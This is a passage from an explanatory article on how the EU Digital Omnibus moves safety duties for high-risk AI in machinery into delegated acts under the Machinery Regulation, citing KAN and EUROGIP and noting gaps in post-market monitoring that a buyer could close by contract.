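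Safety bodies are less sure about the result. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational safety body KAN, describes the machinery amendment as one "presented at short notice and that long remained contentious". EUROGIP accepts that the stated aim is to reorganise the duties without abolishing them, but warns that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

Under the European Union's Omnibus, the Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and the delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own harmonised standards or common specifications for high-risk AI, makers can follow those adopted under the AI Act and be presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for such AI. EUROGIP adds that the existing safety requirements still apply in full.

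This reply is convincing on the bounds, which are already in the Machinery Regulation and don't depend on any further act. It is weaker on feedback loops and monitoring after sale, where a learning machine differs most from an ordinary one. The clause that sets the Commission's deadline has no fallback if the Commission misses it, and the corresponding duties in the AI Act no longer apply to machinery directly. A factory that buys Robot C in 2027 could close the gap with a contract that, for example, requires the maker to monitor what the arm learns and report every injury or near miss.
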